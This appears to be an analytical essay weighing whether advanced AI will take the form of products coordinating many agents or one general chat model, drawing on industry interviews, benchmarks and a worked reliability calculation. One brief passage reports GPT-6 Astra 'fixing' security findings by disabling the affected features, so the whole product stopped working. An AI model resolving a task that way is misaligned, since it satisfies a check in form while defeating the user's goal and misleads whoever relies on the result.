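# Will advanced AI arrive as products that coordinate many systems, or as one general chat assistant?

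## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasters disagree about what form advanced AI will take. Some expect products in which one AI system calls many others while the user works through tables, progress views and controls. Others expect one general model, used through conversation, to take over that work. Both camps can point to existing products. Chat assistants, general-purpose AI products that people use by exchanging messages in one conversation, have had a mass audience since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Companies also sell products that coordinate several AI systems on one job.

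### One request, handled twice

Reconciling accounts means checking each line of a bank statement against a business's books and explaining whatever doesn't match. Suppose the owner of a small firm has January's bank export and the firm's list of account categories, and wants the transactions matched, the problems flagged and the correcting entries drafted.

With a chat assistant, the owner attaches both files, types the request and waits for a message. *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, a demonstration by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows roughly what that message would contain. Of 147 transactions, 128 match existing categories, 13 need a new category and 6 have discrepancies, including a $35 bank fee that nobody recorded and a $234 duplicate payment. Thirteen draft journal entries follow. The owner reads them and finishes by asking for a file that the accounting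 software can import.

Anthropic set its demonstration in Cowork, though, a workspace in its desktop app where messages take up only part of the screen. Claude may begin with clarifying questions and then build a plan, which the owner can review in a sidebar. One panel lists the files Claude has produced, and another lists its source files. An owner who has fallen behind can have Claude work on January and February in parallel. A grey dot in the sidebar marks a session that needs attention.

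Larger firms can go further. In *Agents for financial services* (May 2026), Anthropic offered templates for closing a month's books and reconciling ledgers. A firm that runs them on Anthropic's platform gets separate permissions for each tool and a log of every action, and Anthropic expects a person to approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it. A product built on these templates could easily show unmatched lines in a table, the remaining steps in a progress list and an approve button beside each journal entry. One model might plan the job while a second checks the proposed entries against the firm's accounting rules and ordinary software does the arithmetic.

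### What does the work

Both versions of the January job depend on a model, meaning the trained neural network without the software around it. A language model takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. The model therefore cannot open the bank export itself. It can only produce a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as to search the ledger for payments of $234 or run a script that compares two columns. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for commands on a computer, in which the model proposes a command, separate software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

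That separate software is called the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and runs the model in a loop. An agent is a model that runs in a harness and takes many steps towards a goal, choosing its own actions. By this definition the plain chat assistant may well be an agent too, since it probably made several tool calls to compare two files. So the word "agent" doesn't distinguish the two versions of the job.

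Hugging Face notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. A higher score after an upgrade could therefore come from either.

Now suppose the owner is three months behind. One agent could work through the months in order, or an orchestrator could start a subagent for each month and combine the results. A subagent is an agent that an orchestrator starts for one part of a task. It reasons and calls tools by itself, then returns a result. The orchestrator can be a model or an ordinary program. Combining the results takes work because a transaction can span two months. For example, a cheque that the owner wrote on 30 January and the bank cleared on 3 February will look unmatched in both months, and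 neither subagent has the information to explain it.

People use these words loosely. OpenAI uses "orchestrator" in its account of running commands to mean the software that runs a single model's loop, which most people would call the harness. Two claims about orchestration may therefore be about different things.

Much of the later evidence depends on the distinction between one agent and several, so it needs a more careful definition. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) defines an agent system as a set of agents *A* in a shared environment, with a pattern of communication between them and a policy for coordinating them. In a single-agent system, |*A*| = 1, and one running copy of a model does all the perception, planning and action in one sequential loop. In a multi-agent system, |*A*| > 1, and the agents pass messages or results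 to one another. Tools and a model's review of its own work don't add to the count. An agent that reconciles January using a search tool and a code runner, then checks its sums, is still one agent, but if it hands February to another agent, the system has two.

A router decides which model answers a request and usually passes the whole request to that model, whereas an orchestrator divides a task among several systems. A router might send "what was this $35 fee?" to a small, cheap model and the full reconciliation to a stronger one. The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took it for a single model.

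OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge the parts into one model, and ChatGPT has since relied less on the router. The technology news site The Decoder reported that automatic switching had become an optional setting by March 2026. By mid-October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the "Instant" setting on the Plus and Pro subscriptions no longer moved to a higher thinking level for complex requests, although ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. Whether a product has a router is weak evidence for either forecast, because a company can add or remove one without changing how any single answer is produced.

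The broadest term is compound AI system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, which may be repeated calls to models, retrievers (software that fetches relevant documents) or other tools. The paper's examples include ChatGPT Plus, because it could browse the web, run code and generate images. By this definition, the forecast of "many systems" came true years ago, so the forecast worth testing is that several *agents* will share the work.

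### Two questions, four kinds of product

Even in that narrower version, people tend to confuse two questions, though answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is how many agents work inside the product. The second is whether the user sees a single conversation or an interface with views and controls beyond the chat box.

| | One conversation outside | Richer interface outside |
|---|---|---|
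| **One agent inside** | A chat assistant that answers in messages, using tools where needed | An assistant that works inside a spreadsheet or answers with interactive charts |
| **Many agents inside** | A chat app that hands a request to a group of subagents and returns one reply | A business product that coordinates several agents and gives the user controls over each stage |

The two forecasts are in opposite corners, with the chat assistant at the top left and the orchestrated product at the bottom right. In an orchestrated product, one system calls many others and the user works through controls and views. The business-software company SAP describes something of this kind for accountants, in which an assistant coordinates the agents managing a period close, while users control how far those agents go in posting journal entries, clearing balances and analysing results.

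The top right is easy to overlook. In late October 2026, ChatGPT's answers from GPT-6 could combine text with visuals and interactive elements without a special prompt, and OpenAI listed a single model, GPT-6 Sol, behind every thinking level that offered the feature. This is a generated interface, meaning buttons, charts or whole screens that a model builds for a particular request. Claude's add-in for Excel may also belong here. Anthropic presents it as Claude working directly in the workbook, building models and checking formulas, but an analyst couldn't tell from the spreadsheet whether one agent or five did the checking.

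The bottom left is the strongest challenge to the plain either-or, and companies already sell products of this type. Users of Kimi, a chat app from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can select "K3 Swarm" from the model menu and then describe a task as usual. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, an orchestrator can direct up to 300 subagents, and in later turns Kimi switches between ordinary chat and agent work automatically. It isn't a pure case, since the app also displays the task list and the subagents as they start, but the user still makes one request in one conversation and receives one set of results.

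Developers can completely hide from users that several agents worked on an answer. OpenAI's programming interface has a multi-agent mode in which a "root" agent can start subagents, send them messages, wait for them or interrupt them, and then write the final answer. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, with no fixed limit on how many a run creates in total. In one OpenAI example, three agents review a proposed change to a program, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. The sample code then discards every message except the root agent's final answer. xAI goes further by giving a whole team of agents a single model name. A developer requests `grok-4.20-multi-agent` as if it were one model, and the agents search, cross-check and write up the findings.

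Some consumer products run several instances of a model in parallel, though their names don't indicate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counts Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro among them. A user would see one general model in a chat window, while an engineer would describe the same product as a multi-agent system. Both would be right, so either product could be counted as evidence for either forecast.

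A product can also change cells from one task to the next, so it makes more sense to classify each task than the product. For example, Cowork might reconcile January's accounts with a single agent, then coordinate parallel work when the owner adds February's.

### How to score the forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in detail. The form AGI takes affects what forecasters should watch. If it comes as one model, that model's test results should give some warning, but an orchestrated product could reach AGI by combining parts that each fall short of it. Form also affects how fast AGI would spread through ordinary work, since a chat assistant needs little setup, while an orchestrated product may need fitting to each firm's tools and permissions.

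The forecast of orchestrated products comes true if, when AI meets that definition, more than half of the most demanding work runs through products in which several agents share the task and the user relies on an interface beyond the chat box. The forecast of one general chat assistant comes true if more than half of that work runs through a single conversation with a single agent. If the work instead goes to many agents behind one conversation, the first forecast was right about the agents but wrong about the interface, and it should get half credit. It should also get half credit if the work goes to one agent behind a rich interface, since it was then right only about the interface. Until AGI arrives, evidence can only show which outcome is becoming more likely.

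Borderline products need a rule for each question. The answer for the inside depends on how many agents did part of the task, not counting tools and routers. The answer for the outside depends on whether the user could still do the job by exchanging messages if the panels were removed. The owner with 147 transactions probably could, so that job counts as a conversation even in Cowork. An accounting team that has to approve several hundred entries, each with its own evidence, would probably need the panels.

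Three measures can track the movement, and they will not always give the same result. The most obvious is share of use, but it depends heavily on the unit counted. According to Epoch AI, multi-agent research in Claude used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a simple chat, and 3.75 times as many as a single agent. Counting tokens would therefore make orchestrated products look bigger, while counting people or messages would favor chat, which people use for a great many small questions.

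Share of revenue is a closer measure of what people value, but companies sell the two forms together. A ChatGPT Plus subscription covers Chat, a separate part of the product called Work, and the coding agent Codex, so we can't tell from subscription revenue which of them the customer is paying for.

Where the hardest tasks get done deserves the most weight, because AGI is a claim about demanding work rather than average questions. It is also the hardest of the three to observe from outside, though companies' choices about access give a hint. In late October 2026, Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's top "Pro" setting for difficult tasks, in Work and Codex but not in Chat. More expensive plans offered it in Chat too. OpenAI may expect people to do hard jobs outside the chat window, or it may be rationing an expensive model, and the access rules fit both explanations.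 Records of which tasks people bring to each product, and how often they succeed, would be much better evidence.

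## The case for products that coordinate many AI systems

People who expect products that coordinate many AI systems claim that even a very good model does only part of a demanding job, and that somebody has to build the rest. They don't usually claim that models will stop improving. Their view is plausible, but it could lead either to many agents in one product or to just one agent with good software around it, and they don't always distinguish the two.

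### One model for everything

In an early 2026 episode of his podcast, Lex Fridman spoke with Nathan Lambert, who leads work on the later stages of model training at the Allen Institute for AI, and Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes books on building language models. According to the podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Fridman said everybody was chasing "a general system that's useful to everybody" and suggested that this could plateau. Lambert replied that the dream was "actually kind of dying". He mentioned specialised models and said video generation was a totally different thing. Fridman objected that people at the leading labs were still chasing that dream.

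Raschka's answer was somewhere in between. He expected the labs to keep up their pace and each new model to beat the last, but he thought the gains people noticed would come from more than scale. He said companies had mostly just put each better model into their products, and were now starting to "improve everything around it too", for example by choosing more carefully what text the model receives and how much computation it uses on an answer.

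Lambert then narrowed his claim, saying it depended on what the one system was supposed to do. He called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "a general model that can do a lot of things", and guessed that it could handle his email fairly well once someone worked out how to give it the information and let it send messages. He doubted the idea of a single model in the cloud that runs a person's entire digital life and is far smarter than everybody. He thought getting there from Claude Code would take a leap of faith, though he could see some routes.

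This supports orchestrated products less than the remark about a dying dream suggests, because neither Lambert nor Raschka predicted that one system would call many others. Lambert's doubts were about separate models for separate media and about connections to other software, which a single agent can use. Raschka had said earlier that the future "involves multiple models for different use cases", but he was thinking of someone with one subscription for work and another for private life. Those would be two separate chat assistants, with no product coordinating them.

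### Karpathy's LLM apps

A more exact account comes from Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran computer vision at Tesla. His example is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. He thinks its success revealed a new layer of software, the "LLM app" (LLM stands for large language model), which does four jobs for one kind of work:

1. It assembles the context, meaning the material that the model needs in front of it.
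2. It chains many model calls into a graph, where later calls use the results of earlier ones, and balances performance against cost.
3. It gives the person a graphical interface that fits the task.
4. It has an "autonomy slider", which lets the person decide how much the AI does before a human looks.

For the small firm's January accounts, the first job would be to fetch the bank export and the ledger. The last job would be to let the owner choose whether to approve every entry or see only the exceptions.

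The slider is easiest to understand from Cursor. Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, notes on a June 2025 talk, lists four levels in Cursor. At the lowest, it completes what the programmer is typing. Other commands let it change a chunk of code, a whole file or the entire project. Karpathy saw the same pattern in the search product Perplexity, which offered a quick search, a longer research mode and a "deep research" mode.

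He also suspected that labs and app makers would divide the work. Labs would produce something like a generally capable college graduate. App makers would then "organize, finetune and actually animate teams of them into deployed professionals" by adding private data, feedback loops, and the means to observe and act in a particular trade. He was responding to a question that people in the industry had argued about all year, whether the labs would capture every application themselves.

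An app could do all four of Karpathy's jobs without containing several agents, because a fixed chain of model calls isn't a set of agents and a slider can control a single agent. So the list describes a compound AI system with a good interface. Only the remark about "teams" makes it a forecast of orchestrated products in the full sense.

### Where the argument came from

Eric Drexler had made an engineering case by 2019, arguing that advanced AI might come as a collection of services. In an essay on compound AI systems, published on Berkeley's AI research blog in early 2024, Zaharia and colleagues explained why developers were already building this way.

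"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" argues that improving a system's design is often a cheaper way to get better results than training. In its hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling the training budget raises that to 35%. A system that samples many solutions from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. Systems can also fetch current information and limit each answer to files the user has permission to open. Developers can control a system's output more easily by filtering it or attaching citations. They can also vary the cost to suit the task, since a code suggestion has to be very cheap, while someone who needs a correct legal opinion would happily pay a few dollars for it.

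Several systems that combined models with other software had strong results for the time. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then filtered and scored them, and performed at the 85th percentile of human contestants. AlphaGeometry paired a language model that suggested constructions with a symbolic engine that worked out what followed from them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% with a simple prompt and 90.04% when software sampled 32 reasoned answers and looked for agreement among them.

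The essay predicted that compound systems would remain the best way to get quality and reliability, and products that use search and code tools support that prediction. But some of its examples worked because models in 2024 reasoned poorly unless engineers made them try repeatedly. Labs then trained models to break problems into steps and go back over their work, which Karpathy counts as the main source of progress in 2025. When Raschka discussed a lab's results on Math Olympiad problems, he was fairly sure that the lab had used a lightly fine-tuned model with a lot of computation per answer, and he mentioned no separate geometry engine. The reasons that never depended on weak models have held up better. Training still doesn't give a smarter model this morning's bank balance or the list of employees who may see the payroll.

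### Kilpatrick's claim about AGI

Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's AI Studio and the programming interface for its Gemini models, applied Zaharia and colleagues' idea about good applications to AGI. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025*, Nathan Labenz asked him what was still missing. Kilpatrick named memory and said AGI would be "much more of a product experience". He expected somebody to take a very smart model, perhaps one with 50% better reasoning and 50% better handling of long inputs, and build the right components around it. People would then feel that they were using AGI, although the model alone couldn't do everything the product did.

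He called this a guess and limited it to the short term. He said models might one day handle memory themselves, but he thought that was very far off.

By the following April he was more specific about the form. In AI Native Dev's *Logan Kilpatrick on Who Ships AGI* (2026), he said he would be "very surprised" if AGI turned out to be "just this chat UI" where people type questions. He expected something "very orchestrated", with "a ton of UI complexity". Few people have stated the forecast as directly. But he was also predicting what will persuade people that AGI has arrived, which isn't quite the same as where the ability comes from. A model might have the ability for months before a product makes it obvious.

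Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models' abilities are uneven.
2. Specialised parts, private data and checks supply what a model lacks.
3. People need to see the work and steer it.
4. So the product, rather than the model, carries the capability.

These reasons are all plausible, but the conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that builders keep finding useful things to add as fast as models learn to do without the old ones.

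### Are abilities uneven?

Models have improved, but their abilities are still uneven. Lambert told Fridman that models were excellent at building the visible parts of websites but bad at spreading a training run across many machines, because they had seen so few examples of the latter. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of an interview at a Sequoia Capital event, reports that in April 2026 Karpathy complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure 100,000 lines of code yet tell him to walk to a car wash, where he would need his car. He attributes this unevenness to how labs train models. Labs can automatically reward correct answers when software can check them, such as whether code runs or a sum is right, so models improve most on those tasks.

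In October 2026, the developer Simon Willison (2026) passed on a report from a team that gave coding agents a great deal of freedom. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and then 5.1, could work that way, but the same company's Opus 5.5 couldn't quite. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems from a security review, it switched off the insecure features, and the whole product stopped working.

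Uneven abilities are a reason to combine several models in a product only if one model is strong where another is weak. If every lab trains on the tasks that are easiest to check, their models will probably share the same weaknesses, and a second model won't make up for the first's. Where models do differ, the customer can often just pick the best one. Willison's correspondents had found one model that worked, and nothing in their account suggests that they needed others.

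Lambert's example of video has weakened too. In June 2026 Kilpatrick described Google's Omni as "a single model" that takes any kind of input and can produce any kind of output. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that Google had previously trained about eight models for text, music, images, video and so on, and could have put a hidden router in front of them. Omni does not route requests between separate models. At launch Google offered only Omni's video editing because its other abilities weren't yet good enough, so it had not caught up with the specialized models.

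### What parts and private data add

Some of the added parts are plainly useful. Raschka gave the example of asking who won the 1998 World Cup, which a model can answer more reliably by searching than by trying to remember. He also pointed to research on recursive language models, which split a very long input into smaller tasks. This saves memory and can be more accurate than having the model read everything at once. The harness matters too. Lambert suggested comparing Claude Code with the code editors Cursor and VS Code, using the same model in each, and he found Claude Code "way better". That is one expert's impression, and Claude Code is built around a single general agent. Controlled comparisons of agent teams are better evidence on whether adding agents, rather than tools, helps.

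Private data seems at first to be a stronger reason for specialised products. Raschka expects drug companies, law firms and banks to hire people from the labs and train models on records that outsiders can't get, such as clinical trial data. He also said that no bank gains an edge from ChatGPT if every bank uses the same version, so he imagined one paying OpenAI $100 million for a custom model. Lambert said Cursor was already learning from its customers, and recalled a company post about using their feedback to update a model every 90 minutes.

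Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, sees less value in such data. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that much private data is stored labour, because somebody called the customers, ran the surveys or worked through the cases to produce it. AI can now repeat that labour cheaply, so a competitor can rebuild the data. He makes an exception for data that customers trust a company to use on their behalf, such as a financial portfolio.

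McGrew's distinction looks right, but it helps app makers less than they might hope. The small firm's ledger is the kind of data he exempts, yet the owner can also entrust it to a chat assistant by attaching a file or connecting an account. The outcome therefore depends on whom the customer trusts, and that may be a lab.

### A worked example of checking

The best reason to add parts to an AI product is to check its work, because the gain can be large and we can calculate it. Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one bad step ruins the job. The job then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

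Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry per step. Assume that errors are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and that the checker never rejects correct work. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, *c* the share of errors that the checker catches and *r* the chance that a retry works, each step succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988.

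Over ten steps, that gives 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%. Each job needs ten checks and an average of 0.4 retries, which is very little extra work for the improvement, and doesn't require training a new model.

This tradeoff depends heavily on errors being independent. An agent that misread an instruction once will often misread it again, which lowers *r*. A checker running the same model may misread it the same way and approve the mistake, which lowers *c*.

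| Checker and retry | Each step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 80%, retry works 95% of the time | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 80%, retry works half the time | 97% | 74% |
| Catches 40%, retry works 95% of the time | 96.9% | 73% |
| Catches 40%, retry works half the time | 96% | 66% |
| Catches 80%, retry always repeats the error | 95% | 60% |

Moderate correlation between attempts can therefore remove half the gain or more, and complete correlation removes all of it. Errors can also cluster in particular jobs. In an extreme case, 95 jobs in a hundred have no errors and the other five go wrong at every step. The success rate without a checker is already 95%, and the checker would have to catch ten errors in a row to rescue a bad job. It would do so about 11% of the time, adding at most about half a percentage point to the success rate.

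False alarms do less harm here. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct steps and the agent redoes them, overall success falls from 89% to about 84%, and the number of retries more than triples.

A better model that gets each step wrong 1.2% of the time, instead of 5%, would also reach 89% success, without a checker. Adding the same checker under the original assumptions raises success to 97.5%. The gain is 9 points rather than 29, but the checker still removes over three quarters of the remaining failures. That wouldn't be worth the trouble for a chat about holiday plans. For a bank's payments, the checker remains worth having however good the model gets, as long as errors are costly and the checker makes different mistakes from the agent.

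This favours checkers that differ from what they check, such as ordinary software that adds up the ledger, a test suite, or a model from another lab. It doesn't particularly favour multiple agents, since a single agent can run a test suite or review its own work. Somebody also has to decide what to check. A scanner that looked only for security holes would probably have passed Astra's repair, since a disabled feature has none to find.

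### Do people need to see and steer?

Karpathy favours graphical interfaces because people have to check what an AI produces, and reading is slow. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* summarises his advice as a fast loop in which the AI generates work and the human verifies it, using views such as a line-by-line display of changes. He compares chatting with a model to typing commands at a computer console in the 1980s, and thinks people prefer to take in information visually. The technology analyst Benedict Evans has raised similar doubts about chat as an interface.

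Raschka described similar habits. When he spoke to Fridman, he was still using a coding plug-in that helped without taking over, because he liked to see what was going on. He also pointed out that someone who wants an AI to book a trip has to convey many preferences and private details before it can try, and he thought the interface for that was "really hard".

But some of the heaviest users have moved the other way. Ronacher (2025), in *A Year Of Vibes*, wrote that he used to spend most of his time in Cursor but now mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". Cursor was Karpathy's example of a good LLM app, while Claude Code is an agent in a plain text window. Karpathy made a similar shift. By April 2026 he was saying that the tools had become so good since the previous December that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one.

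Both men are expert programmers, and code is unusually easy to test, so they may not be typical. But their experience suggests that people need to watch each step partly because models are unreliable. The need to steer seems to last longer. While building MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus, Karpathy's agent linked each customer's payment account to their login by matching email addresses, which fails if a customer uses different addresses for the two. Noticing this flaw takes a person who understands what the system is for, and a slider or a coloured display wouldn't necessarily help.

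This kind of steering can happen in conversation. Lambert imagined people managing several agents that each spend a day or two on a feature. He said these people would have dashboards, and his example of a good dashboard was Slack, a messaging app. So the argument for a richer interface is strongest where someone must review many items and take responsibility for each, like the accounting team with several hundred entries to approve. It is much weaker for a programmer who only needs to say what they want and test the result.

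### Does the product carry the capability?

The software built around a model often improves on the model alone today, but people who build these products doubt that any particular part will keep doing so. Varun Mohan, who works on Google's Antigravity coding environment, says in Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026) that anything built around a model is "a massively depreciating asset". Karpathy gave up on his app MenuGen for this reason. It read a menu, generated a picture of each dish and laid out a new page. He concluded that the app "shouldn't exist" after he saw someone give Gemini a photo of the menu with a one-line request and get back, in a single call, the same menu with the dishes drawn in.

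Kilpatrick also thinks models will take over the work of the software around them. In the 2025 interview where he said AGI would be a product, he said models were becoming "systems and agents out of the box", and reported that the audio feature of NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, had gone from 14 steps to four. A year later he estimated that the race to build agent harnesses would last about 12 months before models did that work natively.

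His argument doesn't quite contradict his own forecast, because he uses "model" to mean more than the trained network. He told Sequoia's interviewer that it now includes an "expanding, sprawling system that's built around the weights", with search, code execution and a harness. If "model" means only the trained network, much of what he describes is the harness moving from the app maker to the lab. The user still relies on a system of parts, so he can still claim that AGI will be more than a bare model. But that claim now has little content, since a chat assistant from a lab would satisfy it too.

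People still disagree about how much of these products stays specific to each kind of work. Google runs one harness, also named Antigravity, under many of its products. Kilpatrick guesses that about 80% of it is the same everywhere, with the rest adapted to coding or to a consumer assistant. He still thinks startups can beat the labs in fields the startups know well, because large companies can't focus.

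He also expects more products rather than fewer because, he said, a general product makes people work to get what they want, whereas a calendar app just shows the calendar. That reason is hard to reconcile with his talk of "UI complexity". If he's right, demanding work could end up spread over many simple products with a single agent in each. People would have left the chat window, as he predicts, but the products they moved to would involve very little orchestration.

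## The case for one general model behind one conversation

Forecasters who expect one general model behind one conversation make three arguments. The first is that training will take over work that engineers now do by hand. The second is that an AI that can use office software like an employee won't need a special product for each job. The third is that language can express more kinds of request than any set of buttons. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. Only the first concerns how many parts a product has inside, and only the third directly concerns what the user sees.

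### Training instead of engineering

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan a project as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, and with a fixed amount, about the only way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but as computing power grows, a simpler program that can use it performs better.

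Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and he recalls that they "were not good losers".

Much of what surrounds a model today is human knowledge of this kind. For example, an instruction to match the bank lines before drafting any entries describes how a bookkeeper would do the job. If Sutton's pattern holds, a model with enough training on accounts will work out its own order, and the instruction will stop helping. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of the whole field in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that modern AI may look like ordinary software, with a technique for each ability, but that most of these techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a program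 to predict a very large body of data.

But Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search. The chess program won by search, with special hardware and software. AlphaCode 2 also searched when it generated and filtered its candidate programs, and several agents that try different approaches in parallel are arguably searching too. So the bitter lesson counts against structure that engineers copy from human experts, such as an "analyst" agent that always reports to a "reviewer" agent, but not against using many model calls or even many agents. If Sutton is right, developers should drop the fixed roles well before they give up the parallel work.

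Training also involves plenty of human judgement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model-building recipes and public training data from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small, and frontier models may differ. Still, people had to find, extract and filter that data, so some of the engineering seems to have moved into preparing training data. The user gets a simpler product either way, but the lab now does that work, which is bad news for companies that build apps on top of its models.

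### Doria's essay, and what has happened since

Alexander Doria is the pen name of Pierre-Carl Langlais, who co-founded the French AI company Pleias. Doria's *The Model is the Product* (2025) drew a commercial conclusion from three developments:

1. General scaling was stalling. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, and Doria took it to show that abilities were growing linearly while computing costs grew geometrically. OpenAI couldn't offer such a large model at an affordable price.
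2. "Opinionated" training, which aims at particular kinds of task, was working much better than expected, because reinforcement learning and reasoning together let models learn whole tasks. One of Doria's examples was Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, which had learned to search the web through training.
3. The cost of running models was in free fall. Labs couldn't live on selling tokens and would have to sell finished products.

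Doria therefore expected labs to train the product into the model, and expected companies that build applications to be among the first to suffer.

The claim about scaling is out of date. The evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Researchers measure it by loss. They take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over *N* tokens:

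*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code that it had held out of training. A lower loss means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token (a geometric mean) rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year afterwards.

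Doria had described OpenAI's situation fairly well at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, which by Mowshowitz's account scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So making the model bigger had worked, but it was expensive, which was part of Doria's complaint.

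OpenAI may have had problems that other labs didn't. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. That would make its loss stay flat and then drop sharply, and it looks like the simplest explanation. It also fits what Anthropic published in December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, though the two companies measured it on different data.

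The figures are good evidence that pretraining still improves models, but much weaker evidence about how quickly models become more useful. They don't mean that models are becoming capable seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. OpenAI's held-out data was also small, and Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

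Doria's point about targeted training still holds, and it has better support now than in 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason. Their losses were roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't reflect such gains. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

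The return of scaling changes where Doria's argument leads. In an online discussion, *The model is the product* (2025), Doria told readers that labs had stronger incentives to specialise their models and restrict access to them. That points to separate products, such as a research model and a coding model, rather than one general assistant. Specialising made sense if general progress was over, since a lab that can't improve everything has to choose what to improve. If pretraining keeps improving models generally, a lab has less need to specialise. So the failure of Doria's first premise weakens the essay's forecast and strengthens the forecast of one general model.

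Those who expect orchestrated products can still reply, with good reason, that training absorbs only the work labs train on. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress around the time reasoning models appeared. It found none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. Labs may likewise not have trained their models on work like a small firm's unusual accounts.

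Raschka expected more gains from improving what surrounds the model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. On this account, a model will always need some harness, but the lab's own general harness would be enough, so the argument gives little support to specialised products.

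### A worker who needs no special product

Suppose a model could open a small firm's accounting package, read the firm's email and ask the owner about anything odd. The owner would then have little reason to buy a separate AI product for bookkeeping, just as owners don't buy special software for each new bookkeeper they hire.

The best-known version of this idea is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay published after he left OpenAI. He predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company would take on like a new hire. It would join the company's message channels, use the same software as everyone else and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He thought chatbots already had more intelligence than people could use, and that three changes would make it usable. Much longer inputs would let a company brief a model as it briefs a recruit.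 More computation per task would let the model plan, notice mistakes and keep working. Full use of a computer would let it work in ordinary applications.

Fitting a weak model into a company's processes takes a lot of dull work. Aschenbrenner thought the AI remote worker might well arrive before companies had finished that work, in which case much of their effort would be wasted.

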